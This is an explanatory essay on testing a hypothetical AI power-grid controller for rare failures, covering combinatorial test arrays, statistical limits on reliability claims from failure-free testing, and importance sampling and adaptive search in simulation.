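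These records have a bias that is hard to measure. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and the more complicated failures may well be the ones that people described badly. A failure that needs ten conditions would also be rare and hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to enter a bug database with its cause worked out. However, some browser and server reports did not make clear whether a condition was necessary. The researchers counted it when in doubt, so some of their highest numbers may be too high.

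Testing may also change the distribution. The 2010 guide suggests that as people find and fix the simple faults, those that remain need more conditions to trigger them. The network security flaws fit this idea, since they were found in products already in use and only 17% needed a single condition, but the medical devices do not, since they were also in use and two conditions were enough for 97% of their failures.

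Some evidence suggests that the method works in practice. In each of ten software projects at six companies, two small teams tested the same application, one choosing tests by hand and the other using a pairwise tool. *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that the pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more in total. Justin Hunter, who ran the study, had founded a company that sells such tools. Because the study compared pairwise tests with tests chosen by hand, it gives little evidence about whether an array is much better than a large random suite.

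### What "effectively exhaustive" means

If every failure of a program depends on at most t conditions, a test suite that covers every t-way combination will trigger them all, and running the remaining scenarios would reveal no further failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls 4-way to 6-way coverage "effectively exhaustive" for this reason. It reports that in several studies such coverage found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but says there is "no guarantee of finding all defects".

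Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo acknowledge that nobody can know in advance how many conditions must combine to cause a system's failures. They propose using the history of similar systems, so that if no failure in a class of software has ever involved more than four conditions, testers might cover combinations of five. This is sensible, but the first AI controller for a power grid would have no such history. Pairwise coverage alone is too weak for critical systems, since the 2010 guide estimates that it may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more.

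The 2004 paper also uses "effectively exhaustive" only for conditions with a small set of separate values. It uses "pseudoexhaustive" when testers divide a continuous quantity such as temperature into levels, because they then assume that one value in a level can stand for all the others. The paper adds that the approach may be less effective for real-time software and other software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. A grid controller has continuous inputs and works in real time, so both reservations apply to it.

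### The heatwave as a 3-way combination

In the controller's list of conditions, Dalrymple's example corresponds to air above 35 °C, a transformer at its highest level of loading, and the thickest cloud. A pairwise array for the controller would have about 60 tests, judging by the sizes ACTS produced for four and six levels. Those tests can include at most 60 of the 125 possible combinations of the three conditions, so they must miss more than half, quite possibly including this one. An array of strength 3 must include it, and its roughly 420 tests would take seven minutes at one simulation a second.

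Dalrymple also calls the heatwave unexpected. If the controller fails only when the demand forecast is wrong as well, the failure depends on a fourth condition. A 3-way array might combine the heat, the loaded transformer and the cloud only with an accurate forecast, and the controller would pass. Covering every 4-way combination would take about 3,000 tests, or 50 minutes. All this assumes that testers listed the right conditions and levels.

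That is a large assumption. The list includes each transformer's loading but not its temperature, and a transformer with a broken cooling pump can overheat at a moderate load. No array built from this list would include that case, whatever its strength. Missing conditions and values can matter more than missing combinations. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a number conversion failed in its software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo point out that the failure required only one condition, a higher horizontal velocity than the earlier Ariane 4 had reached. A single test at the new rocket's velocity would have exposed the fault.

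Combination tests can also miss a failure that depends on an exact value. The medical device failed on day 31. A tester who had chosen "more than 30 days" as a level and represented it by day 40 would have recorded the 4-way combination as covered without triggering the failure. Testers can split wide levels into narrower ones, which requires more tests, or run each combination at more than one value.

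An array also does not control the order of events. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) developed a partial solution called a sequence covering array. Their example is a system with six events that can happen in any of 720 orders, where each test may take hours because operators set it up by hand. The array covers every possible order of any three events, though other events may come between them. There are 120 such sequences and each run contains 20, so at least six runs are needed. For the grid, cloud would arrive before the transformer overheats in some tests and after it in others. The array would not control the time between the two events, which can determine the outcome.

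In addition, the interaction rule is a finding about faults in programs, whereas Dalrymple is worried about the failure of a whole grid. At least eight conditions contributed to the Iberian blackout, though the collapse may not have needed all of them. Even if none of a controller's software faults involves more than six conditions, the controller can still face physical chains of events that do.

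### Learned systems

The most likely explanation for the interaction rule does not carry over to neural networks. An ordinary program makes decisions at branches, where conditions determine what it does next. The 2010 guide counted the variables in 7,685 branches of aircraft software. About 74% depended on a single variable, 94% on at most two and 99% on at most four. If few branches involve many variables, few failures will involve many either. A typical neural network has no such list of branches. It combines its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, so any number of them can affect the output at once.

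NIST nevertheless recommends the method for self-driving cars and similar systems. *Autonomous Systems* cites a fatal crash in which a car in autonomous mode encountered a white truck against a bright sky, and treats it as a rare combination of four factors: the truck, the sky, and the truck's height and angle. It suggests that covering all 5-way to 7-way combinations can give high assurance. For the grid controller, 7-way coverage would need at least 78,125 tests. But the count of four depends on how the analysts described the crash afterwards. Nobody knows whether the same network would still have failed if every other feature of the scene had been different.

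The same page quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues of ways to test automated driving systems. Tests with 3-way coverage found every type of fault under study, while random tests and a search method did not do so in every experiment. This supports covering combinations as a way to find faults. It doesn't rule out remaining faults triggered by combinations of more than three factors, because the experimenters could compare the methods only on types of fault they knew about.

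Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether a learned model's predictions depend on only a few features. They used Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and then added features one at a time to find a minimal set that determined the prediction. They tested logistic regression, XGBoost and support vector machines on three standard datasets about income, mushrooms and breast cancer. Most predictions depended on only a subset of the features.

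That result is encouraging but weak as evidence about rare failures. None of the three models is a deep neural network, and the datasets are small tables with named columns. More importantly, the result concerns most predictions, while a safety engineer worries about the few that are wrong. A controller could base nearly all its decisions on two or three conditions and still make its worst mistake because of an interaction among ten.

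### Predicting large combinations from small ones

If the effects of conditions combine in a regular way, testers could test only combinations of a few conditions and predict the results for larger ones. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tried this on five neural networks. Four worked on images of handwritten digits, everyday objects, road scenes and German traffic signs, and the fifth judged whether two questions had the same meaning. The researchers altered the inputs, for example by changing the brightness, zooming in or adding typing errors, at six levels from none to severe. For each combination of levels, they measured the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly.

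Three kinds of alteration with six levels each, counting "absent" as a level, make 216 combinations. Of these, 91 have at most two alterations and 125 have all three. If the alterations acted independently, testers could multiply the accuracies measured under each one. A network that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate alterations would then be right about 50% of the time under all three. Alterations often don't act independently, so Arif and colleagues trained a statistical model on the results from the 91 combinations and used it to predict the other 125. They also ran all 216 combinations to check the predictions.

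The predictions were fairly good. More than 90% were off by no more than 10 percentage points, though this figure includes the combinations used for training. For the hardest group, the 27 combinations with all three alterations at severity 3 or more, the predicted average accuracy was off by at most 10.9 points for any of the five networks. Four kinds of alteration give 1,296 combinations, and results from the 171 with at most two alterations predicted the rest about as well. The method reduced the number of network runs by 60–80%.

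This is the best evidence here that results from small combinations help predict results from large ones in neural networks. Predictions were worse for the digits and the traffic signs, where the joint effects were less regular. The experiment also supports part of Dalrymple's worry, because accuracy fell and varied more as the number of alterations rose. Arif and colleagues warn that the method can go wrong when an effect appears only with three or more alterations, and they recommend running some 3-way tests if testers suspect such an effect.

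A prediction that a network is right 95% of the time, give or take five points, can help find weak areas, but it cannot distinguish a power grid controller that fails once in a thousand decisions from one that fails once in a billion. The method predicts averages over many inputs, while the interaction rule is about finding individual failures.

### Combinations in the training data

An ordinary program with a fault usually fails every time the triggering combination occurs, so one test of that combination is enough to find it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues at Virginia Tech and NIST (2025) point out that a learned model is different because its behaviour depends on how often each combination appeared in training. A single example of a heatwave with cloud, among a million training examples, may have almost no influence on the model. They therefore measured how often combinations occur in training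 data, not just whether they occur, and studied how uneven frequencies affect performance.

Their pilot study used one public dataset and several classical learning algorithms. Uneven frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not necessarily remove it. A tester therefore cannot assume that a combination is safe because it was common in training, or that collecting more examples will improve performance on a weak one.

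Checking for missing combinations can still be useful. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an image classifier that was trained to recognise aircraft in pictures from Southern California and did worse on pictures from Northern California. A classifier trained on the northern pictures did no worse on the southern ones. The northern pictures contained 10% more of the feature pairs found in the south than the southern pictures contained of those found in the north. In related work, adding a few pictures chosen to fill such gaps improved accuracy more than adding the same number chosen at random. Engineers could search the grid controller's training data for all 142,500 3-way combinations and run extra tests on those that are rare or absent.

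Testers would need to test each combination more than once. A network that copes with heat, cloud and a loaded transformer in one scenario may fail when the other 17 conditions change, because any of them can affect its output. Testers can ask for an array in which each combination appears several times, for example at least ten, with different settings of the other conditions. This improves the chance of finding a failure that depends on further conditions, but testers can no longer argue that one passed test is enough for each combination.

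Someone also has to choose the conditions, which is fairly straightforward for a grid but harder for a network that reads raw images or text. Lanus and Freeman note that the conditions that affect an AI system may not be known in advance, and that it can be difficult even to say which of them are present in a given input. They report that one way to find out which conditions matter is to leave a combination out of the training data, retrain the model, and see whether it does worse on that combination. In satellite pictures of aircraft, the resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both false alarms and missed aircraft, while the season affected only missed aircraft. Other researchers cover combinations of a network's neurons instead of named conditions, but *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that this takes a great deal of computation for large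 models.

### A controller that acts over time

All these experiments on learned models concern single predictions. A grid controller makes a series of decisions, and each one changes the grid it has to manage next. Fifty slightly poor decisions in a row can drain the batteries before the evening peak, even though one alone may be harmless.

In principle, testers could treat each condition in each hour as a separate condition. A day then has 480 conditions, with about 2.3 billion 3-way combinations. Because the number of tests grows so slowly, about 2,700 random day-long simulations would cover nearly all of these combinations. But the simulations would hardly ever include a real heatwave, because a hot day, which an engineer regards as one condition, has become a 12-way combination. If each hour's temperature level is random, the chance that a given 12-hour period stays above 35 °C throughout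 is one in 244 million.

Testers can fix this by adding the length of the heatwave to the list as a separate condition. But they must know that it matters, and do the same for every other effect that builds up, such as falling battery charge or worn switchgear. Even then, they cannot use the interaction rule to decide whether testing combinations of three or six conditions is enough, because its evidence comes from counting the conditions behind failures in conventional software, and the researchers were cautious about software that depends on sequences of events.

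The controller also determines many of its own later conditions. It sets the output of the gas plants and the charge in the batteries, which affect voltages and flows. Testers can choose the starting scenario and the outside events, but if they also set the grid's state partway through the day, they may be testing a state that this controller would never have produced. In the same way, the Iberian operators added to the danger when their measures against the oscillations raised the voltage. An array of starting scenarios may therefore cover every 3-way combination at the beginning of a simulation and miss many that arise an hour later.

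Testers can at least measure this afterwards by recording every simulation and listing which combinations occurred at each stage and which never did. Some of the missing combinations will be impossible under this controller. For each of the others, testers must work backwards to find a starting point and a series of events that lead to it.

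## How much failure-free testing can show

Covering arrays help testers find failures, but they can't show how often the grid controller will fail in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can remove the faults, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will happen. In acceptance testing, testers draw scenarios at random from the operational profile, so most tests are uneventful.

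### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds for the next. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row, but only a 5% chance of passing 300. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore argue that the failure rate is probably below 1%, since a worse system would pass all 300 less than one time in 20.

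In general, the 95% upper bound p on the failure rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), for example, all 604 language-model outputs eventually passed an automatic check. The exact 95% bound on the failure rate and the approximation 3/604 are both about 0.5%.

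"95% confidence" means that a controller slightly worse than the limit has about a one in 20 chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a company built only controllers that were slightly worse than the limit, every controller that passed would still be worse than the limit.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count operating time instead of individual tests. Suppose the grid's owner allows the controller one dangerous failure in 10,000 years. To show with 95% confidence that the controller meets this limit, testers need about 30,000 failure-free system-years, where a system-year is one controller running for one year. A thousand identical controllers would take 30 years to accumulate them.

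A good controller may still fail such a test. One that fails once in 20,000 years, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 years without a failure. In the method Wiesbrock describes, testers assume that the true rate is about half the limit, then choose enough tests to keep down both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. For an 80% chance of accepting this controller, still at 95% confidence, testers would need about 194,000 system-years and could allow up to 12 failures, which would be tolerable only in a simulator because the failures are dangerous.

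All these figures assume that the tests are independent, their mix matches the operational profile, the system stays unchanged, and the test oracle recognises every failure.

### The chance of surviving as long again

An owner may prefer to know how likely the controller is to run for the next ten years without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this with Bayesian statistics, where an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. To represent ignorance, they treated every possible rate as equally likely.

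If the true rate is λ failures per hour, the chance of t₀ hours without failure is e^(−λt₀). After such a run, the assessor's belief in each rate is therefore proportional to e^(−λt₀), so high rates have become very implausible. The chance of surviving a further t hours at rate λ is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the updated belief gives

chance of surviving a further t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is 9%. The assessor can be 99% sure only that it will get through the next 10 hours. To be 99% sure that the grid controller will run for ten years without failure, the owner would first need to see it do so for 990 years.

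The same starting belief reproduces the rule of three, since it gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/t₀. But it is a strange belief about a carefully engineered system, because it makes a rate between 100 and 101 failures an hour as plausible as one between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that it was rather unrealistic, and worked out what an assessor who started with a more favourable opinion of the system could conclude.

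In one example, a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor wants a 50% chance that it will last a million. Starting from one suitable prior belief, the assessor reaches 50%, but that belief already gave the system a 46% chance before any testing. Other prior beliefs that lead to the same answer start even closer to 50%. The test added almost nothing, so the assessor needs some other good reason for the initial 46%.

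### Aircraft software and the limits of debugging

The most demanding targets come from aviation, where a common requirement is less than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure must be 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. The two NASA researchers calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, for the first failure:

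| Units on test at once | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A failure-free run must last three times as long to support the target at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli add that testers rarely have more than 10 of these systems because they are so expensive.

Testers normally repair the faults they find, so they might be able to predict a very low failure rate from how much each repair improves the program. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan removed bugs one at a time from six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

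At ten inputs a second, the flight target requires fewer than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input, and the trend reaches that level after 23 repairs. But testers can repair a bug only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to cause one. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

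Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run it for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th, for 70 times. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, which leaves the rare ones. In a study of large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. As Zhao points out, removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. The number of bugs fixed is therefore a poor measure of reliability.

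Engineers could instead have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can check each version's error rate in a reasonable time, but to check that the errors are independent they have to look for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

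Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. A tester who then assumed that the versions fail independently would rate the system more than 300 times as reliable as it is. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on the same data are likely to share weak points too.

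### Slow systems and fast simulators

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run much faster than real time. Their formula for the average time to the first failure in testing is

test time = R × K × t / P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in real use, t is the length of the mission in hours, and P is the permitted probability of failure during it. For the same flight target, with a tenth of a second per test, the results are:

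| Inputs in real use | Average test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They warned that the table is optimistic. Slow systems usually do more computing for each input, so R tends to rise as K falls. Checking each answer may also take longer than producing it. They also thought systems slow enough to benefit would usually fall outside the class of real-time systems they were writing about.

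The grid controller is easier to test because its target of one failure in 10,000 years is about a hundred times less strict than the flight target, and simulated copies cost less than aircraft computers. If the controller makes a decision every five minutes, it will make about 3.2 billion decisions in 30,000 years. At a tenth of a second each, these would take one computer ten years, or 1,000 computers about four days.

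But the first big disconnections in the Iberian blackout came within half a minute, so a simulation with five-minute steps could miss the whole collapse. With a decision every second, the same 1,000 computers would need three years, or longer if each step required a detailed model of the voltages. That is expensive but possible, so a grid controller with this target comes under the exception, or close to it, in terms of computing time.

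Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and accepted that faster, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they argued that this made other doubts more important, such as whether the oracle and the test harness are completely trustworthy. The harness is the equipment and software that feed a system its inputs and record its responses, which for a grid controller includes the simulated grid. If the simulator's programmers assume that every power station follows the voltage rules, as Red Eléctrica's daily calculations did, the controller could pass 30,000 simulated years of testing without meeting the conditions of April 2025.

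Some hypothetical cases show how much each assumption matters. In each one, the controller has completed 30,000 simulated years without a recorded failure:

| Assumption | How it might be wrong | Failure rate the test then supports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | The simulator replays the same 40 years of weather 750 times, and the weather alone determines whether the controller fails | One in 13 years |
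| Correct operational profile | Heatwaves fill 1% of simulated time but 3% of real time, and all failures happen in heatwaves | One in 3,300 years |
| Trustworthy oracle | The oracle misses half of the dangerous failures | One in 5,000 years |
| Unchanged system | Engineers retrain the controller after the test | None, without a further argument that the new version is no worse |

Running the same simulator for longer would not expose any of these errors. Zhao argues that, in testing generally, more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not correct an unrepresentative profile, a biased judge or a false assumption of independence. The weather case is probably the hardest to avoid, because nobody has 30,000 years of records. Testers can generate artificial weather, but its rare extremes then come from a statistical model.

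What testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing. Safety-related systems range from a few lines of code to an air traffic control network. Other writers often cite Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In 2011 the two wrote that claiming the same limits for all systems "would be absurd", and they denied having proposed a fixed limit.

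### Combining tests with weak prior evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how engineers designed the controller, how similar systems have performed, or whether it has a simple backup that engineers could check thoroughly. But the Bayesian calculation needs a prior belief that assigns a weight to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. If they choose a curve because it is mathematically convenient, they may unintentionally add optimism that no evidence supports.

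Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only one or two statements from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design target". Infinitely many complete beliefs are consistent with such a statement. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test, so the assessor's confidence should be at least that high whichever belief is right.

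*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a hypothetical self-driving car. The designers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, who have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The assessor only wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. By the rule of three, this takes 275 million miles without a fatal accident.

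Suppose the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets the design target. The least favourable assumption is that the other 10% is the probability that the car is only just worse than a human driver, since that is the kind of bad car most likely to pass. Such a car has a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a fatality, while a car that meets the target is almost certain to do so. After 69 million miles without a fatality, the probability that the car is the worse one has therefore fallen from 10% to about 5%, which gives the assessor the required 95% confidence. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the target needs 476 million miles, far more than the rule of three suggests.

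The same formula works for the grid controller. Suppose its designers aim for one failure in a million years, and the owner again needs 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 years:

| Confidence in the design target before testing | Clean system-years needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 50% | about 30,000 |
| 10% | about 52,000 |

The saving in testing in the first row comes almost entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence, since the test raises it by only five percentage points. The method makes this reliance explicit and keeps the assessor from accidentally adding other assumptions, but someone still has to justify the 90%. No amount of failure-free testing can justify a claim stricter than the design target, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the system is better than that.

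Zhao and colleagues also worked out how much more testing a system needs after it changes. Suppose the developer releases a new version after the car has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no further testing is needed. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million more clean miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version did, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the car meets the design target. This is a problem for neural networks, because engineers can seldom be 99% sure that retraining has made nothing worse.

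Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to find the worst-case chance that a system will handle its next m demands without failure, even if it has already failed some tests. In one example, the assessor wants a 99% chance of success on all of the next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 clean tests are enough, which agrees with the formula t₀/(t₀ + t). With the conservative method, the assessor keeps only three facts about that starting belief, such as a one-in-10,000 chance that the failure probability is below one in 10,000, and needs between 39,000 and 47,000 clean tests, depending on which facts are kept.

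A single failure raises the total to 9,229 tests with the complete belief, and to between 52,000 and 63,000 with the conservative method. With some weaker sets of facts, no number of failure-free tests can make up for one failure. For cases where engineers repair the fault that caused a failure, Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright, which found it more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume the repair changed nothing than to ignore all the earlier results and start again. Salako and Muhammad conclude that demonstrating extremely high reliability is still often infeasible, and that the conservative method can do it only with prior beliefs that strongly influence the result.

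### When clean results lower confidence

All the calculations so far treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens if an assessor is not quite sure of this. One of their examples is a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, with a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. By the usual formula, about 46,000 failure-free tests would support meeting that target at 99% confidence.

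At the opposite extreme from independence, every test repeats the result of the one before. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing the first test, and if it does, it passes all the others. A million tests therefore provide no more evidence than one. Real tests are rarely so closely linked, but a harness that generates only easy cases has much the same effect, and so does an oracle that cannot recognise a certain kind of failure.

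If an assessor allows even a small chance that the test oracle is broken, their confidence in the system may rise at first as clean results accumulate, then fall. Suppose the assessor thinks the system fails at best once in 100,000 demands. A system with that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row, but only one chance in 22,000 of passing a million. A broken oracle would pass it every time. After a million clean tests, a broken oracle is therefore the more plausible explanation, even if it seemed very unlikely at the start.

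Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculated how much a small doubt about the independence of tests can weaken a reliability claim. After 100,000 failure-free tests, an assessor who was certain the tests were independent could claim, with 99% confidence, a failure probability below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. An assessor who had initially assigned a 0.35% probability to results tending to repeat could claim only a failure probability below 0.1, a bound about 2,000 times higher. The difference is so large because, after the tests, that 0.35% has grown to about 1%, which is all the doubt that 99% confidence allows. At 95% confidence, the same initial doubt would make little difference.

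These are worst cases, and a reasonable assessor need not believe them. They are useful for showing when further testing has stopped helping and the testers should examine their equipment instead. For example, the testers can plant a known fault in the controller and see whether the oracle reports the failure. Genuine failures can help in the same way. In Salako and Zhao's calculations, a system that fails a few times and then passes a very long series of tests can eventually justify more confidence than one that never fails, because the failures show that the tests do not all give the same result.

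Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system might have no faults, because a fault-free system also passes every test. If an assessor starts out 70% confident that a simple nuclear protection system is fault-free, tests without failures can only raise that confidence. Salako and Zhao do not extend this argument to self-driving cars, whose machine learning is imperfect and whose task is complex. The argument probably does not apply to an AI grid controller either, so the controller's testers have more reason than most to investigate a suspiciously long run without failures.

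## Searching simulations for rare failures

A controller can fail in a simulator without harming anyone, so testers can try to measure how often it fails. In plain random simulation, they draw scenarios from the operational profile, run them and count the failures. If the controller fails with probability p per run, n runs produce about n × p failures, and that count typically varies by about its square root. To estimate p to within about 10%, testers need about 100 failures, a count that typically varies by 10. That takes about 100/p runs. If p is one in a million, they need 100 million runs, which would take one computer about three years at one simulation per second.

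Nearly all of those runs would be uneventful. Testers can avoid most of them with importance sampling, which means running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality, then correcting the result for the difference.

### Importance sampling step by step

Suppose the grid controller fails only when heat, cloud and a heavily loaded transformer coincide. This combination occurs in one in 10,000 scenarios, and the controller fails in 1% of those, so its overall failure probability is one in a million.

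The testers draw 10,000 scenarios that contain the combination and another 10,000 from the ordinary operational profile. They give each scenario x a weight,

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is its probability in real use and q(x) is its probability in the tests. A scenario with the dangerous combination is about 5,000 times as likely in the tests as in real use, so its weight is 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Any other scenario is half as likely, so its weight is 2. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs:

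estimate = (1/n) × (sum of w(x) over the failed runs).

About 100 of the dangerous runs fail. Their weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 gives the correct failure rate of one in a million. The estimate rests on about 100 failures, so it is as precise as the one from plain simulation, but it took five and a half hours of computing instead of three years.

Like any estimate of a failure rate, this one is only as accurate as the operational profile. Long simulations add another problem, because a run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If testers make each of 100 steps 10% more likely than it is in real use, the run's weight shrinks by a factor of nearly 14,000. Small differences between runs then produce enormous differences in weight, so a few runs can determine the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* gives this kind of variability as a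 reason many methods for testing self-driving cars handle only short stretches of driving with few other road users.

### A precise estimate that is ten times too low

Now suppose the controller also fails on certain mild spring days, when demand is low and the voltage climbs quickly. The testers have not thought of this. These failures have a probability of nine in a million, so the true probability of failure is ten in a million.

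The 10,000 ordinary runs have only about a 9% chance of including one of the spring failures. If they include none, the testers see the same 100 heatwave failures as before and report a rate of one in a million with an error of about 10%, when that rate is ten times too low. If a spring failure is included, it has a weight of 2, as much as 10,000 heatwave failures, and the estimate jumps to about 100 in a million, which is ten times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions. But a team that tests once will almost certainly get a wrong answer, usually one that is too low and has a small reported error.

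Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this can happen even with a single condition. In their example, the condition follows a bell curve and the system fails at both extremes, but the testers sample around only one. The estimate settles on the probability of that extreme alone. Testers normally judge accuracy by the scatter in their results, which in this case will very probably look acceptable.

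One response is to calculate a bound that allows for what the testers may have missed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, mix targeted and ordinary runs, as the grid testers did. If a share α of the runs is targeted, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is one half. They use this limit to derive an upper bound that holds with confidence 1 − β:

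bound = estimate + √(2V × ln(2/β) / n) + 7W × ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted results. For the grid example at 95% confidence, the first two terms add up to only 1.3 in a million, but the third is about 860 in a million. The testers estimated one failure in a million runs, yet can guarantee only that there is less than about one in 1,160. By the rule of three, 20,000 ordinary runs without a failure would have given a tighter bound, about 150 in a million. Importance sampling therefore saves far less work when testers want a guarantee than when they want an estimate.

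The bound is more useful when failures are less rare. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated car that follows another and must brake in time. A simplified model had classed a set of starting distances and speeds as safe, assuming the car braked at 8 metres per second squared. The simulated car braked at only 3 metres per second squared, so some of those starting points led to collisions. As the number of runs grew, the new bound approached the true failure probability faster than a standard bound from plain simulation.

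Arief and colleagues instead try not to miss any region where failures occur. They train a neural network on earlier runs to draw a boundary around the failures, and adjust the boundary to include some safe scenarios rather than leave out dangerous ones. They then sample around the most likely failure in each part of the enclosed region. The estimated failure rate may be too high but should not be too low.

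This guarantee requires that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success. That assumption is reasonable for a bridge but doubtful for a neural network. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues examined eight openly available autopilots for a similar property they call rationality, which means that an autopilot that passes a hard test also passes easier versions of it. Most of the autopilots lacked this property.

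### Steering the simulation towards failure

Testers must know roughly which scenarios are dangerous before they can sample them more often. In adaptive search, an algorithm looks for them by running a scenario, measuring how close the controller came to failing, and using the result to choose the next scenario. Suppose the hottest transformer stays 12 °C below its limit in the first run. The algorithm raises demand a little, and the margin falls to 8 °C. Delaying the cloud by an hour increases the margin, so the algorithm brings it forward instead, and the margin falls to 3 °C. After a few dozen more runs, the transformer overheats in a scenario that random simulation might not have produced in a billion runs.

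A search that always follows the steepest path can keep returning to the same failure. Dietrich and colleagues therefore choose some scenarios at random and the rest with a statistical model that predicts which untried scenarios would fail and how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm favours scenarios near the predicted boundary between success and failure, especially where the prediction is uncertain. DNV, a company that assesses industrial safety, describes the same work in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* and explains that runs deep inside a clearly safe or unsafe region are less informative.

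Engineers can study and repair each failure that a search finds. But the number of failures found depends on how the algorithm searched, so it does not measure how often the controller would fail in use. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* that these search methods produce only counterexamples. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because the controller may be very safe or the algorithm may have looked in the wrong places.

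Testers can combine the two methods by searching for a dangerous region and then estimating its contribution to the overall failure probability with new random, weighted runs. They cannot simply reuse the search runs, because the algorithm chose each of those based on earlier results. An importance-sampled estimate can also miss failures that the search did not find. In the grid example, a search that started from hot days might never have reached the spring failures.

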